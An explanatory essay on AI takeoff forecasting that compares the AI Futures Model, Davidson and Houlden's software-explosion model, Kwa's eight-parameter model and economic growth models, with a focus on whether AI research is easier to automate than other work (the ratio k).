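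Once AI does all the research, improvements in taste alone may be able to keep progress accelerating. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Ignoring other inputs, each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the previous one. Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling took about 20% longer than the last. With his full range of values, successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations.

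The forecasters disagree about how quickly taste improves, which affects the length of takeoff more than any other parameter. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the rate was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Changing only this value in Kokotajlo's settings lengthened the time from AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years. After seeing early results from a research-taste test by P-Zero Research, Lifland later raised his rate to 2.3 and his estimate of a top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4. If his β is unchanged, each doubling now takes about 7% longer than the last. With Kokotajlo's rate instead, each doubling would be about 11% shorter than the last.

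### From research to every other field

The AI Futures Model does not represent occupations such as accounting or engineering, so it uses a rule to determine when AI that excels at research also excels at everything else. It measures progress in jumps, each equal to the gap in research taste between a median and a top researcher. The user chooses how many jumps beyond the SAR an AI must go to count as TED-AI. The AI Futures Project calls this translation "very rough".

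At the point of full automation, the number of jumps plays the same role as k, and Lifland's December 2025 values can be used to convert between them. A jump multiplies taste by 3.7, which is about 1.9 doublings, and each doubling of taste takes about four doublings of effective compute. One jump therefore takes about 7.6 doublings of effective compute, or a factor of nearly 200. A user who places TED-AI one jump beyond the SAR is assuming a k of about 200, and half a jump corresponds to a k of about 14. With Kokotajlo's faster improvement in taste and a top researcher's taste of 4, a full jump corresponds to a k of only about 40. These conversions ignore the model's upper limits on taste.

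The modellers tested this assumption in a sensitivity analysis. The number of jumps is one of several parameters that can lengthen the time from AC to ASI beyond six and a half years, though the rate at which taste improves matters more. The number of jumps affects only the date at which AI can do nearly all other work. The model has no equivalent of 20% of the goods pool, so it can't produce Davidson's measure of takeoff speed.

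The model also leaves out automated chip research, automated chip production and economic growth, so the forecasters adjust its results by hand. In December 2025, Lifland raised the probability that ASI would follow an AC within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly for this reason. In August 2026, Halstead capped the time from AC to TED-AI in each simulation at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with each of the four options equally likely. These adjustments suggest that the modellers think the missing feedback matters most when software progress alone does not produce a fast takeoff.

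### The forecasts and their conditions

The forecast dates moved earlier during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first shift to faster growth in time horizons and the increasing usefulness of coding agents. The table gives the median dates the forecasters published after adjusting the model's output.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
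| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Before the November 2026 update | SAR | around the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In August, Halstead gave a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. If both forecasts are right, AI could go from doing all AI research to doing nearly all other cognitive work within months.

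The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a slowdown is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for one, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The main reason for the November change was a METR report on Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which implies that AI's contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, on this measure, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the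 schedule in *AI 2027*.

Other writers are more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. His objection applies most directly to the horizon method. It is weaker against the METR report, which also used interviews and productivity estimates from inside Anthropic, and Naam says Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. But the acceleration measured in that report comes from benchmark scores, so his doubts still apply to it.

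### A model that starts after research is automated

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, also leaves out the period before full automation. Its model starts when AI can already do all AI research and estimates how far software would then improve without additional chips.

They derive the calculation from a standard growth equation with the same form as GATE's:

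growth rate of software efficiency = constant × N^λ × S^(−β)

N is the number of AI researchers, and λ measures how much is lost when more of them work in parallel. On a fixed stock of chips, N rises in proportion to software efficiency (S). The returns to research (r) equal λ ÷ β, so each doubling of S takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last when r is 2, and 41% more when r is 0.5. The other main inputs are the initial speed-up from deploying the automated researchers and the distance to the limits of software.

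Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the contribution from more compute.

An estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt illustrates the possible scale. A millionfold improvement in software might turn 30,000 expert-level AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, into 30 million far more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast. The paper describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little confidence. Davidson has since conceded that the limits of software are much more uncertain than the range in the simulations implies. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions.

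The model has no parameter equivalent to k, so Davidson and Houlden could not test its effect. But the model's results show how long a given k would delay the automation of other work. Epoch AI estimates that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so three years of progress multiplies it by about 1,700. If fully automating the goods pool takes up to 1,700 times as much effective compute as fully automating research, there is about a 60% chance that AI could do all the work in the goods pool within a year of being able to do all research.

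This conversion is optimistic in assuming that better algorithms on the same chips would improve AI at nursing or law as much as ordinary progress does. If those fields need new training data from hospitals and courts, collecting it could take much longer.

The AI Futures Project criticises the model on other grounds. Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on trends in how much compute AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and they express every improvement as an equivalent number of extra researchers working in parallel. The AI Futures modellers think research taste is a more natural measure of improvement and would drive most of any intelligence explosion. In their own model, compute also grows during the explosion.

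### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa covers the earlier period, when AI automates a growing share of research, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and two equations:

growth rate of software efficiency = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln(E)])

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate. L ÷ (1 − f) is the labour on each task that people still do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much labour and compute contribute. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of research, and v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

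Kwa makes several deliberately cautious assumptions. Automation approaches 100% but never reaches it, and extra work on automated tasks can't make up for scarce human work on the others. He also ignores the possibility that AI develops better research taste than any human. Even so, his median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's.

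E fixes the position of the research curve, whereas k relates that position to a goods curve, which this model lacks. Kwa sets E indirectly, by assuming that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the whole research curve by a factor of between 5 and 100, depending on v. If goods requirements were held fixed, k would change by the same factor. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the assumed share has only a modest effect on the date of 99% automation, which depends most on β and v.

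Kwa's range for v also implies that research may take longer to automate than Davidson assumed. Under that range, going from 20% to 99% automation takes 3.9 to 10.9 OOMs of effective compute, whereas Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs to go from 20% to 100%.

The power on labour, α, is important for k. Kwa's assumptions put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, because much of AI research consists of experiments that need compute. At 99% automation, people can put 100 times as much work into each remaining task, but this makes software progress only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. The METR report on Anthropic gives some support for a low α. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were 12 times as productive as without AI, while AI seemed to make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. An α of 0.21 would reconcile these figures. The comparison is crude because the estimates come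 from informal polls and interviews that did not cover everyone at the company.

Such a low α makes a larger k much less valuable. Automating half of research doubled the pace of progress in the earlier worked example, but it raises the pace by only 15% if α is 0.2. With α at 0.2 and everything else unchanged, goods takeoff lasts 6.5 years at k = 1 and 5.9 years at k = 10, a reduction of 9% instead of 37%. The reduction grows to 17% if AI can multiply the labour on each remaining task by up to 100 instead of 10. Better research taste would increase it further by making each experiment more valuable. The effect of k therefore depends on whether AI makes research more productive mainly by doing more work or by making better choices.

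### The gains and costs of dropping the goods pool

Modellers who leave out the goods pool don't have to estimate how much effective compute it takes to automate teaching, law or plumbing diagnosis. They can use data from a few companies, such as productivity surveys and trials of coding tools. Kwa argued in February 2026 that direct measures of uplift could give better estimates than time horizons, and uplift became the AI Futures Project's preferred method six months later. New evidence can also change the forecasts quickly, as the METR report did in November.

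The data still cover only a short period. Kwa would like to test his model on the years before 2026 but considers this impractical because AI automated very little research before 2025. A model with a narrower scope can also still be complex. The AI Futures Model needs many of its 33 parameters to represent the separate contributions of coding, taste and experiments.

The largest drawback of these models is that they can't show what happens to the rest of the economy as AI research is automated. Two people could agree on every input to Kwa's model and still disagree by a decade about when AI will be able to do a fifth of the tasks in the goods pool. His results couldn't settle the disagreement, because the goods pool does not affect them.

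The models also leave out the feedback from AI revenue to investment in chips. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, after which the annual growth factor falls from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. Compute follows this path even in simulations where AI can do 99% of research by 2032 and would presumably be earning enormous sums elsewhere in the economy. The AI Futures Model also takes the growth of compute as given. By August 2026, Halstead thought its projections, unchanged since December, were too low, because he expected AI companies to invest more.

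## Growth models that automate research and production separately

Economists were studying automated research several years before the Full Takeoff Model appeared. Their growth models include both research and the production of goods, the two activities that the requirement ratio (k) compares, and machines can do a different share of the work in each. The modeller chooses the two shares, without modelling training runs, and calculates how fast the economy then grows.

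### Automating goods and automating ideas

Much of this work starts from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018). They treat AI as the latest in a long line of machines, such as looms and steam engines, that have taken over particular tasks. The Full Takeoff Model's task-based production functions belong to the same tradition. Aghion and colleagues first model AI automating the production of goods and services, then of new ideas, and then ask whether growth could reach a singularity, which in these models means infinite output in a finite time.

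*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* draws on the economist William Baumol's idea of cost disease, in which growth comes to depend on essential work that is hard to improve as machines make other products cheap. Because of this effect, if AI automates the production of goods, growth can remain steady and capital owners' share of income can stay constant, well below 100%, even when automation is nearly complete. The same effect can prevent explosive growth if AI automates the production of ideas.

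An appendix describes how AI could slow growth. New products take business from older ones, and AI could make this happen more often. Firms would then expect to lose the profits from a discovery sooner, so if some steps of research still need people, firms may invest less in those people.

### When automating research makes growth accelerate

A small model of this kind is enough to derive the condition for acceleration. The number of people is fixed, tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, and the economy reinvests a constant fraction of its output in machines. With r for the returns to research, long-run growth follows two equations:

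growth in technology = r × machines' share of research × growth in machines

growth in output = growth in technology + machines' share of production × growth in machines

Suppose the stock of machines grows by 10% a year. If output grows by more than 10% as a result, the economy can buy machines at a faster rate, and growth accelerates. If output grows by less, growth fades unless the number of people rises. Acceleration therefore requires:

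r × machines' share of research + machines' share of production > 1

For research in general, Davidson uses an r of about one third, and he attributes half of production to capital. Automating all research would then give 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83, which is less than the required 1. To reach 1, AI would also have to take over a third of the cognitive work in production, or about half with GATE's lower capital share of 0.35.

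Automating production affects growth more than automating research does in this model. If machines did all production, even a small amount of automated research would make growth accelerate. Trammell and Korinek similarly find in their literature review that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

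AI research is a special case because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI workers. For software progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, the condition is:

r × AI's share of software research > 1

With Davidson's r of 1.25 for software, AI would need to do more than 80% of the research for progress to accelerate. If r were below 1, acceleration would also require better chips or higher spending.

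### How hard tasks stop the acceleration

Both conditions assume that machines' contribution depends only on the share of tasks they do. With bottlenecks, their contribution also falls as machine work becomes more plentiful. The next table shows how much a 1% increase in AI's work raises total research input when ρ, the parameter for substitution between tasks, is −1.

| AI's work on each of its tasks, relative to people's work on each of theirs | AI does half of the tasks | AI does 90% of the tasks |
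|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| 10 times as much | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| 100 times as much | 0.01% | 0.08% |

These percentages replace AI's share of research in the condition. When AI does 90% of software research and has only just caught up with people, the result is 1.25 × 0.90, or 1.13, and progress accelerates. Once AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks, the result is 0.59 and progress stops accelerating, because the extra work is on tasks that no longer limit it.

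Acceleration can continue if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. When AI's work on its own tasks is practically unlimited and ρ is −1, research input is inversely proportional to the square of people's share of tasks. For research input to grow by 10% a year, people's share has to fall by about 5% a year, for instance from 50% of tasks to 47.5%. For it to grow faster each year, people's share has to fall by a larger percentage each year.

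### How much of a research field AI has to automate

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this reasoning to a single research field. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Its rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In his main example, machines do half the tasks and receive a third of the budget, and ρ is −1.

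| Change in AI | Pace of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| The same, but only for half of those tasks, because AI cannot replace equipment such as microscopes | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks at their existing average productivity | 2.25 times |
| Machines take over 25% of human tasks and become infinitely productive | 4 times |
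| Machines take over 90% of human tasks and become infinitely productive | 225 times |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. In his example, AI cannot do this, however capable it is, until it takes over about half of the tasks people now do. If it takes over 60% of those tasks, machines must become roughly 100 times as productive to reach that speed, compared with roughly ten times if it takes over 80%.

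The halfway threshold depends on ρ. Jones bases his value of −1 partly on his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, where −1 was the estimate for the median field. The study varied the people in a team, so the figure may not apply to machines. With Davidson's value of −0.5, Jones's formula would give a threshold of about 30% of human tasks.

Jones also gives a historical argument for strong bottlenecks. A computer can do a statistical calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that speeding up a narrow set of tasks achieves little, but weaker evidence about AI that can also choose the question and interpret the answer.

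He expects slow-moving fields to create a second bottleneck in the wider economy. If two equally important fields combine with a ρ of −1, infinite progress in one of them can at most double the combined result. If AI automated nearly all of AI research but little of medicine, energy or construction, AI research could speed up enormously while general living standards rose only modestly.

That argument treats each field's automation as given. AI research differs from other fields because its results help to automate those fields, so fast progress in AI research could eventually remove the second bottleneck. How soon this happens depends on how much harder the other fields are to automate, and Jones's model does not represent that difference.

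### Feedback between sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models sectors as a network in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. Automation strengthens both technological feedback, such as better software helping people design chips, and economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

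Their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, combines full automation of software research with 5% automation in the other sectors and reaches a singularity within six years. The equations should not be taken literally at that point, but the simulation suggests that the rest of the economy need not be highly automated for growth to accelerate.

Davidson's 2023 inputs show why a figure as low as 5% can matter. Suppose the effective compute for running AI grows by 1% and the number of people stays fixed. In the simplified equations of the Full Takeoff Model, the output of goods then grows by 1% multiplied by AI's share of the cognitive tasks in production, once capital has grown in step with output. Spending on chips grows by the same amount. Hardware research gains both from AI's work and from the extra equipment, and its r of 5.2 magnifies the gain. Adding the effects on software,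 FLOP per dollar and spending gives the condition for acceleration:

1.25 × software share + 3.6 × hardware share + 2.6 × goods share > 1

With 5% automation in hardware research and goods production, the last two terms add up to 0.31. Full automation of software research then leads to acceleration if its r is above 0.69, whereas software alone would need an r above 1. The lower threshold matters because r may have fallen below 1 by the time software research is fully automated. The calculation leaves out bottlenecks, physical limits and the years it takes to build factories, so it can indicate whether growth accelerates but not when.

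Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which growth continued only while people's share of tasks kept falling. The strength of the result therefore depends on the assumed pace of automation.

Forethought has published a non-mathematical account based on the same line of work. It gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

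| Feedback loop | Chance that it is enough by itself |
|---|---|
| AI improves software | about 50% |
| AI improves chip technology | about 65% |
| AI produces more chips | about 80% |

The loop with the best odds also depends most on the goods pool, because making more chips requires building and running factories. If k is large, AI will automate software research well before it automates factory work. Progress would then rely for some time on the software loop, which has the worst odds of the three.

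### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the software loop with current data. Recursive self-improvement usually means AI improving AI, but METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any such feedback and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether there is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up even when human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

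Their calibration does not use an automation share. It goes directly from the capability of AI to the amount of research that gets done, and the condition is:

returns to research × rise in research effort per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

Capability is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate from the historical relationship between compute and scores that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points, so doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5. They put the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 6.5, so each additional point must raise research effort by about 15%.

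Recent progress seems to have fallen short of this. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

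The conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. The paper lists several published estimates of this rate, and each implies a different threshold if research effort still triples every year.

| Annual improvement in algorithms | Returns to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (the largest training runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
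| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest rate, 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes, which would raise the threshold again. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

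The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI's usefulness rose steeply towards the end. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 between Anthropic's surveys of September 2025 and April 2026. If AI gained half of the 16 points in that time, the recent rate was about 15% a point, right at the threshold.

METR estimates that AI makes overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Spread over the same 16 points, that speedup would be only about 3% a point, which suggests that the loop is further from the threshold than the surveys imply. The comparison is rough because METR's estimate concerns newer models.

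Better algorithms may also need more training compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, an improved algorithm would add nothing until developers had enough compute for a larger run. Automated research could then produce a stock of good ideas that developers couldn't use until they had more chips.

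The calibration leaves out economic feedback, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower. Their theory includes it, and there output can mean either world output or the revenue of one AI company. The second interpretation matters if k is large, because a company that earns enough from automated programming can buy more chips while AI still does little of the wider economy's work.

### Acceleration that stays inside AI research

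Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could become far better at optimising code and training methods while improving slowly at tasks where the data is messier and the results can't be checked quickly.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if the research loop is strong enough to offset any decline in the effect of better algorithms on those capabilities. Suppose the research loop has a total strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 means acceleration, and each 1% improvement in algorithms reduces their effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, so they do not accelerate even though progress in algorithms does.

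A constant k rules out a long acceleration in AI research alone, because it fixes the distance between the two pools and a burst of research progress soon carries AI across it. Cunningham and colleagues allow the distance to grow as algorithms improve, in which case AI research could speed up for years without a comparable change elsewhere. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though they think a narrow system might discover methods that help AI learn other work.

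A similar problem can arise within AI research. If training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, even infinite improvement in that step can at most double overall efficiency. Growth would then speed up only temporarily. Measures of research automation could therefore look impressive even if AI were speeding up only the parts of research that are easy to check.

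### From automation shares to effective compute

In these models, automating more of research than of production can determine whether growth accelerates. If AI can do 10% of the cognitive tasks in goods production and 10% of software and hardware research, the total in the three-sector condition above is about 0.75, which is below the threshold for acceleration. If AI can do 30% of the research, with production unchanged, the total is about 1.7, which is above the threshold. Bottlenecks would reduce both totals, but research would still count for more than production, mainly because the returns to hardware research are high.

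The models don't determine what value of k would produce that lead. On the evenly spread curve from the worked example, k would be 10 if the effective FLOP gap is 4 OOMs, about 3 if it is 2 OOMs, and 100 if it is 8 OOMs. Jones proposes measuring the shares directly, by dividing a field's work into tasks and comparing the performance and cost of people and AI on each one. Such measurements would show how far ahead research is at a given moment. To estimate k, researchers would also need to know how much more effective compute AI needs to do the same share of other work.

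## Is AI research easier to automate than other work?

The evidence about the requirement ratio (k) is indirect. Forecasters argue from what researchers do all day, from what AI companies have an incentive to build, and from scattered figures on how much people use AI. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research early could mean any of three things:

- Research tasks need less effective compute than other tasks.
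- AI companies try harder to automate research than other work.
- Research has fewer barriers to putting AI to work, such as regulation or wary customers.

Only a difference in effective compute makes k larger than 1. Suppose AI could learn programming and accounting from training runs of the same size, but an AI company spends a year building practice exercises for programming before it starts on accounting. AI then learns programming a year earlier, even though k is 1. k is also 1 if one AI system can do both jobs but the law requires a human accountant, even though it will affect programmers first.

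The distinction affects forecasts because faster growth in effective compute shortens the lead that comes from k but not the other delays. For example, it doesn't shorten the wait for a regulator, or the time needed to collect training data from accountants unless AI speeds up the collecting too.

### Reasons to expect a ratio above 1

Davidson assumes that research is "somewhat easier" to automate than work in the broader economy. One reason to agree is that the goods pool includes the perception and moment-to-moment decisions in manual jobs such as plumbing and nursing, whereas software research consists mostly of text, code and numbers. AI developers have far more text and code to train on than data about physical tasks such as using a wrench. If AI needs more effective compute to learn perception and movement from poorer data, k is above 1.

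Mistakes also matter less in research. A surgeon has to get nearly every operation right, but a researcher can try many ideas and keep the one that works. If each of an AI system's ideas for more efficient training independently has a one in ten chance of working, the system has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts. AI could therefore be useful in research at a level of reliability that would be unacceptable in surgery. This argument is strongest for ideas that a company can test cheaply. It is weaker for ideas whose benefits appear only in a very large training run, because a company can afford few of those runs.

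Existing automation may also make AI research easier to automate. Davidson accepts the objection that his model ignores how automating one task can standardise the work and so make nearby tasks easier to automate. An AI company that keeps its code, tests and experiment records in a form AI can read may need less capable AI to automate the next task than a hospital where much of the information is in people's heads. If so, quick adoption at AI companies would gradually lower the training requirements for research, and the distinction between deployment barriers and k would be less sharp.

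The high pay of AI researchers is a weaker argument for a large k. If the first capable systems are expensive to run, companies will start by using them to replace their most expensive staff. That affects where companies use AI, but not how much training AI needs to do the work.

### The case that research needs the same skills as other jobs

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against the idea that AI will automate science first and everything else afterwards. They think this idea depends on research being mainly abstract reasoning, which seemed the easiest work to automate with the AI models of the time. But most research also requires agency (pursuing a goal through many steps without supervision), an understanding of images and other material besides text, and the ability to keep track of a long project.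 They expect that AI with all these skills could do most other jobs too.

Erdil and Barnett's main example is the medical scientist. O\*NET, a survey of American occupations, lists 14 tasks for this job. They judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for 6 of them, such as writing journal articles and grant applications, but for only one of the five most important. Weighted by the survey's importance scores, the 6 tasks make up 40% of the job. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, complex use of a computer, or physical presence. They conclude that much of research involves physical work and advanced agency.

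The medical example is weak evidence about AI research, because software researchers don't prepare tissue samples, and Davidson's two pools leave out manual work in any case. Of the eight tasks that need more than reasoning, three consist largely of handling samples, toxic materials or equipment. Without those three, reasoning alone covers 6 of the remaining 11 tasks, or 55%. Hardware research is closer to medicine, since engineers have to test materials and chip designs. Using a single k for both kinds of AI research could therefore hide a large advantage for software and little or none for hardware.

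A larger problem is that k compares two pools, and Erdil and Barnett apply their test to only one. They mention shop workers, estate agents and IT professionals as examples of more common jobs but do not break those jobs into tasks. Shop workers stack shelves and estate agents show people round houses, so reasoning alone would not be enough for those jobs either. Such a test could suggest a value for k only if someone applied it to both pools.

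Their forecast is also compatible with a k well above 1. They expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary work before it can do all research. On the evenly spread curve from the worked example, when AI can first do all research, it can also do 80% of the goods pool if k is 10, and 60% if k is 100. Evidence against a large k would have to compare equal shares of the two kinds of work, for instance by showing that AI can do half of the goods pool about as early as it can do half of research.

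The hardest research tasks give better grounds for doubting that k is above 1. A researcher may need months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and AI may need a lot of compute to learn from such slow feedback. Davidson estimates that tasks with a month of thinking per lesson need about 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more training compute than tasks with ten seconds, roughly in proportion to the time. If the hardest research tasks take a month per lesson and the hardest tasks in the goods pool take a day, fully automating research would need about 30 times more effective compute than fully automating the goods pool, and k at full automation would be about 0.03. Such a low value is unlikely, because the goods pool also contains long tasks, such as building a business. But the example shows why an advantage in programming may not extend to all of research.

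AI may also have to meet a higher standard in research. When Davidson estimates how much more productive AGI would be than people, he considers a hundredfold gain because every copy could be as good as the best worker. He leaves this gain out for research because most researchers are already near the top of the worldwide range. By the same reasoning, matching a typical researcher is harder than matching a typical worker.

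These arguments favour a k above 1 for software research at low and middle levels of automation, where programming and cheap experiments make up much of the work. The case is much weaker for hardware research and for the last tasks that AI takes over. If k falls towards 1 as automation nears completion, research's early advantage will shorten takeoff less than a constant k would, as in the earlier example where k fell from 10 to 1.

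### Whether AI companies will put research first

The title of the Epoch AI essay makes a claim about economic value, which has no direct bearing on k. AI could find research very easy even if research were worth little. Value does influence which work AI companies try hardest to automate, however, and Erdil and Barnett give several reasons why research is worth less than people assume:

- Research by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth from 1988 to 2022. With a similar contribution from public research, the total is 0.4 points, about a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in output per hour of work.
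- The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research.
- Even if all growth in total factor productivity came from research, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%. A 1% increase in labour raises it by about 0.6%.
- Much of the benefit of an invention goes to people outside the firm that paid for it.

Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies will earn more from systems that do ordinary office work than from systems that help biologists.

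Their figures cover research in every field, but an AI company has stronger reasons to automate its own research. A better training method improves all its products, and it may be able to keep the method secret. It also understands the work, has years of its own code and experiment records to train on, and can use a new system without first finding a customer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. Such effort could lead to AI research being automated before other work even if k were exactly 1.

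Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automating AI research would speed up AI much. They point out that experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that researchers need more experiments to make more progress. They compare this with American manufacturing, where economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 0.7. That is equivalent to a ρ of about −0.43, a slightly looser bottleneck than Davidson assumes between tasks. If researchers and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in manufacturing, Erdil and Barnett say, a feedback loop through software alone would die out before efficiency had risen tenfold.

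They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research. The argument, like Kwa's low estimate of how much extra labour adds to research, concerns the effect of k, not its size.

### How to measure the ratio

Suppose AI becomes able to do a given share of research a years before it can do the same share of the goods pool, and effective compute grows by g OOMs a year in between. The ratio at that share is then:

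log10(k) ≈ a × g

For example, AI might be able to do 20% of research after a training run of 1e29 FLOP, and 20% of the goods pool after a training run of 1.6e30 FLOP. The second figure is 16 times the first, so k is 16. If effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, those training runs are a year apart. The next table gives the k implied by other leads and growth rates.

| Research's lead over the goods pool | k at 0.5 OOMs a year | k at 1.2 OOMs a year | k at 2 OOMs a year |
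|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 year | 3.2 | 16 | 100 |
| 2 years | 10 | 250 | 10,000 |

Small errors in the dates change k greatly. At 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, a lead of one year, give or take six months, implies a k between 4 and 63.

The dates also have to be for when AI could do the work, not when people began to use it. Suppose businesses in general take two years to adopt AI that can already do a job, while AI companies take six months. If AI does 20% of research three years before it does 20% of other work, slower adoption accounts for a year and a half of the difference. At 1.2 OOMs a year, the remaining year and a half implies a k of about 63. Ignoring adoption would give a k of about 4,000.

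Davidson suggests measuring what AI could do by going through the tasks in people's jobs and asking whether AI could readily perform each one. He concedes in the *Takeoff speeds report* that this would involve many arbitrary judgements, but thinks it could still support rough conclusions. To estimate k, researchers would need to apply the same judgements to both pools and repeat the exercise for several AI systems with known effective compute. They would also need to check whether developers had prepared equally good training material for both kinds of work. Otherwise they might mistake developers' extra effort on one kind for a lower training requirement.

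Davidson weights tasks by pay, which may be a poor guide to the importance of research tasks. More precisely, Davidson defines a task's weight as the percentage by which output rises when people do 1% more of it. This matches the task's share of pay only if the organisation divides its resources efficiently. In a laboratory with plenty of programmers but few good ideas, choosing experiments should count for more than its share of the payroll.

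### The figures from 2026

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. For the wider economy, a common figure is the share of firms that tell the US Census they use AI. That share rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (both August 2026).

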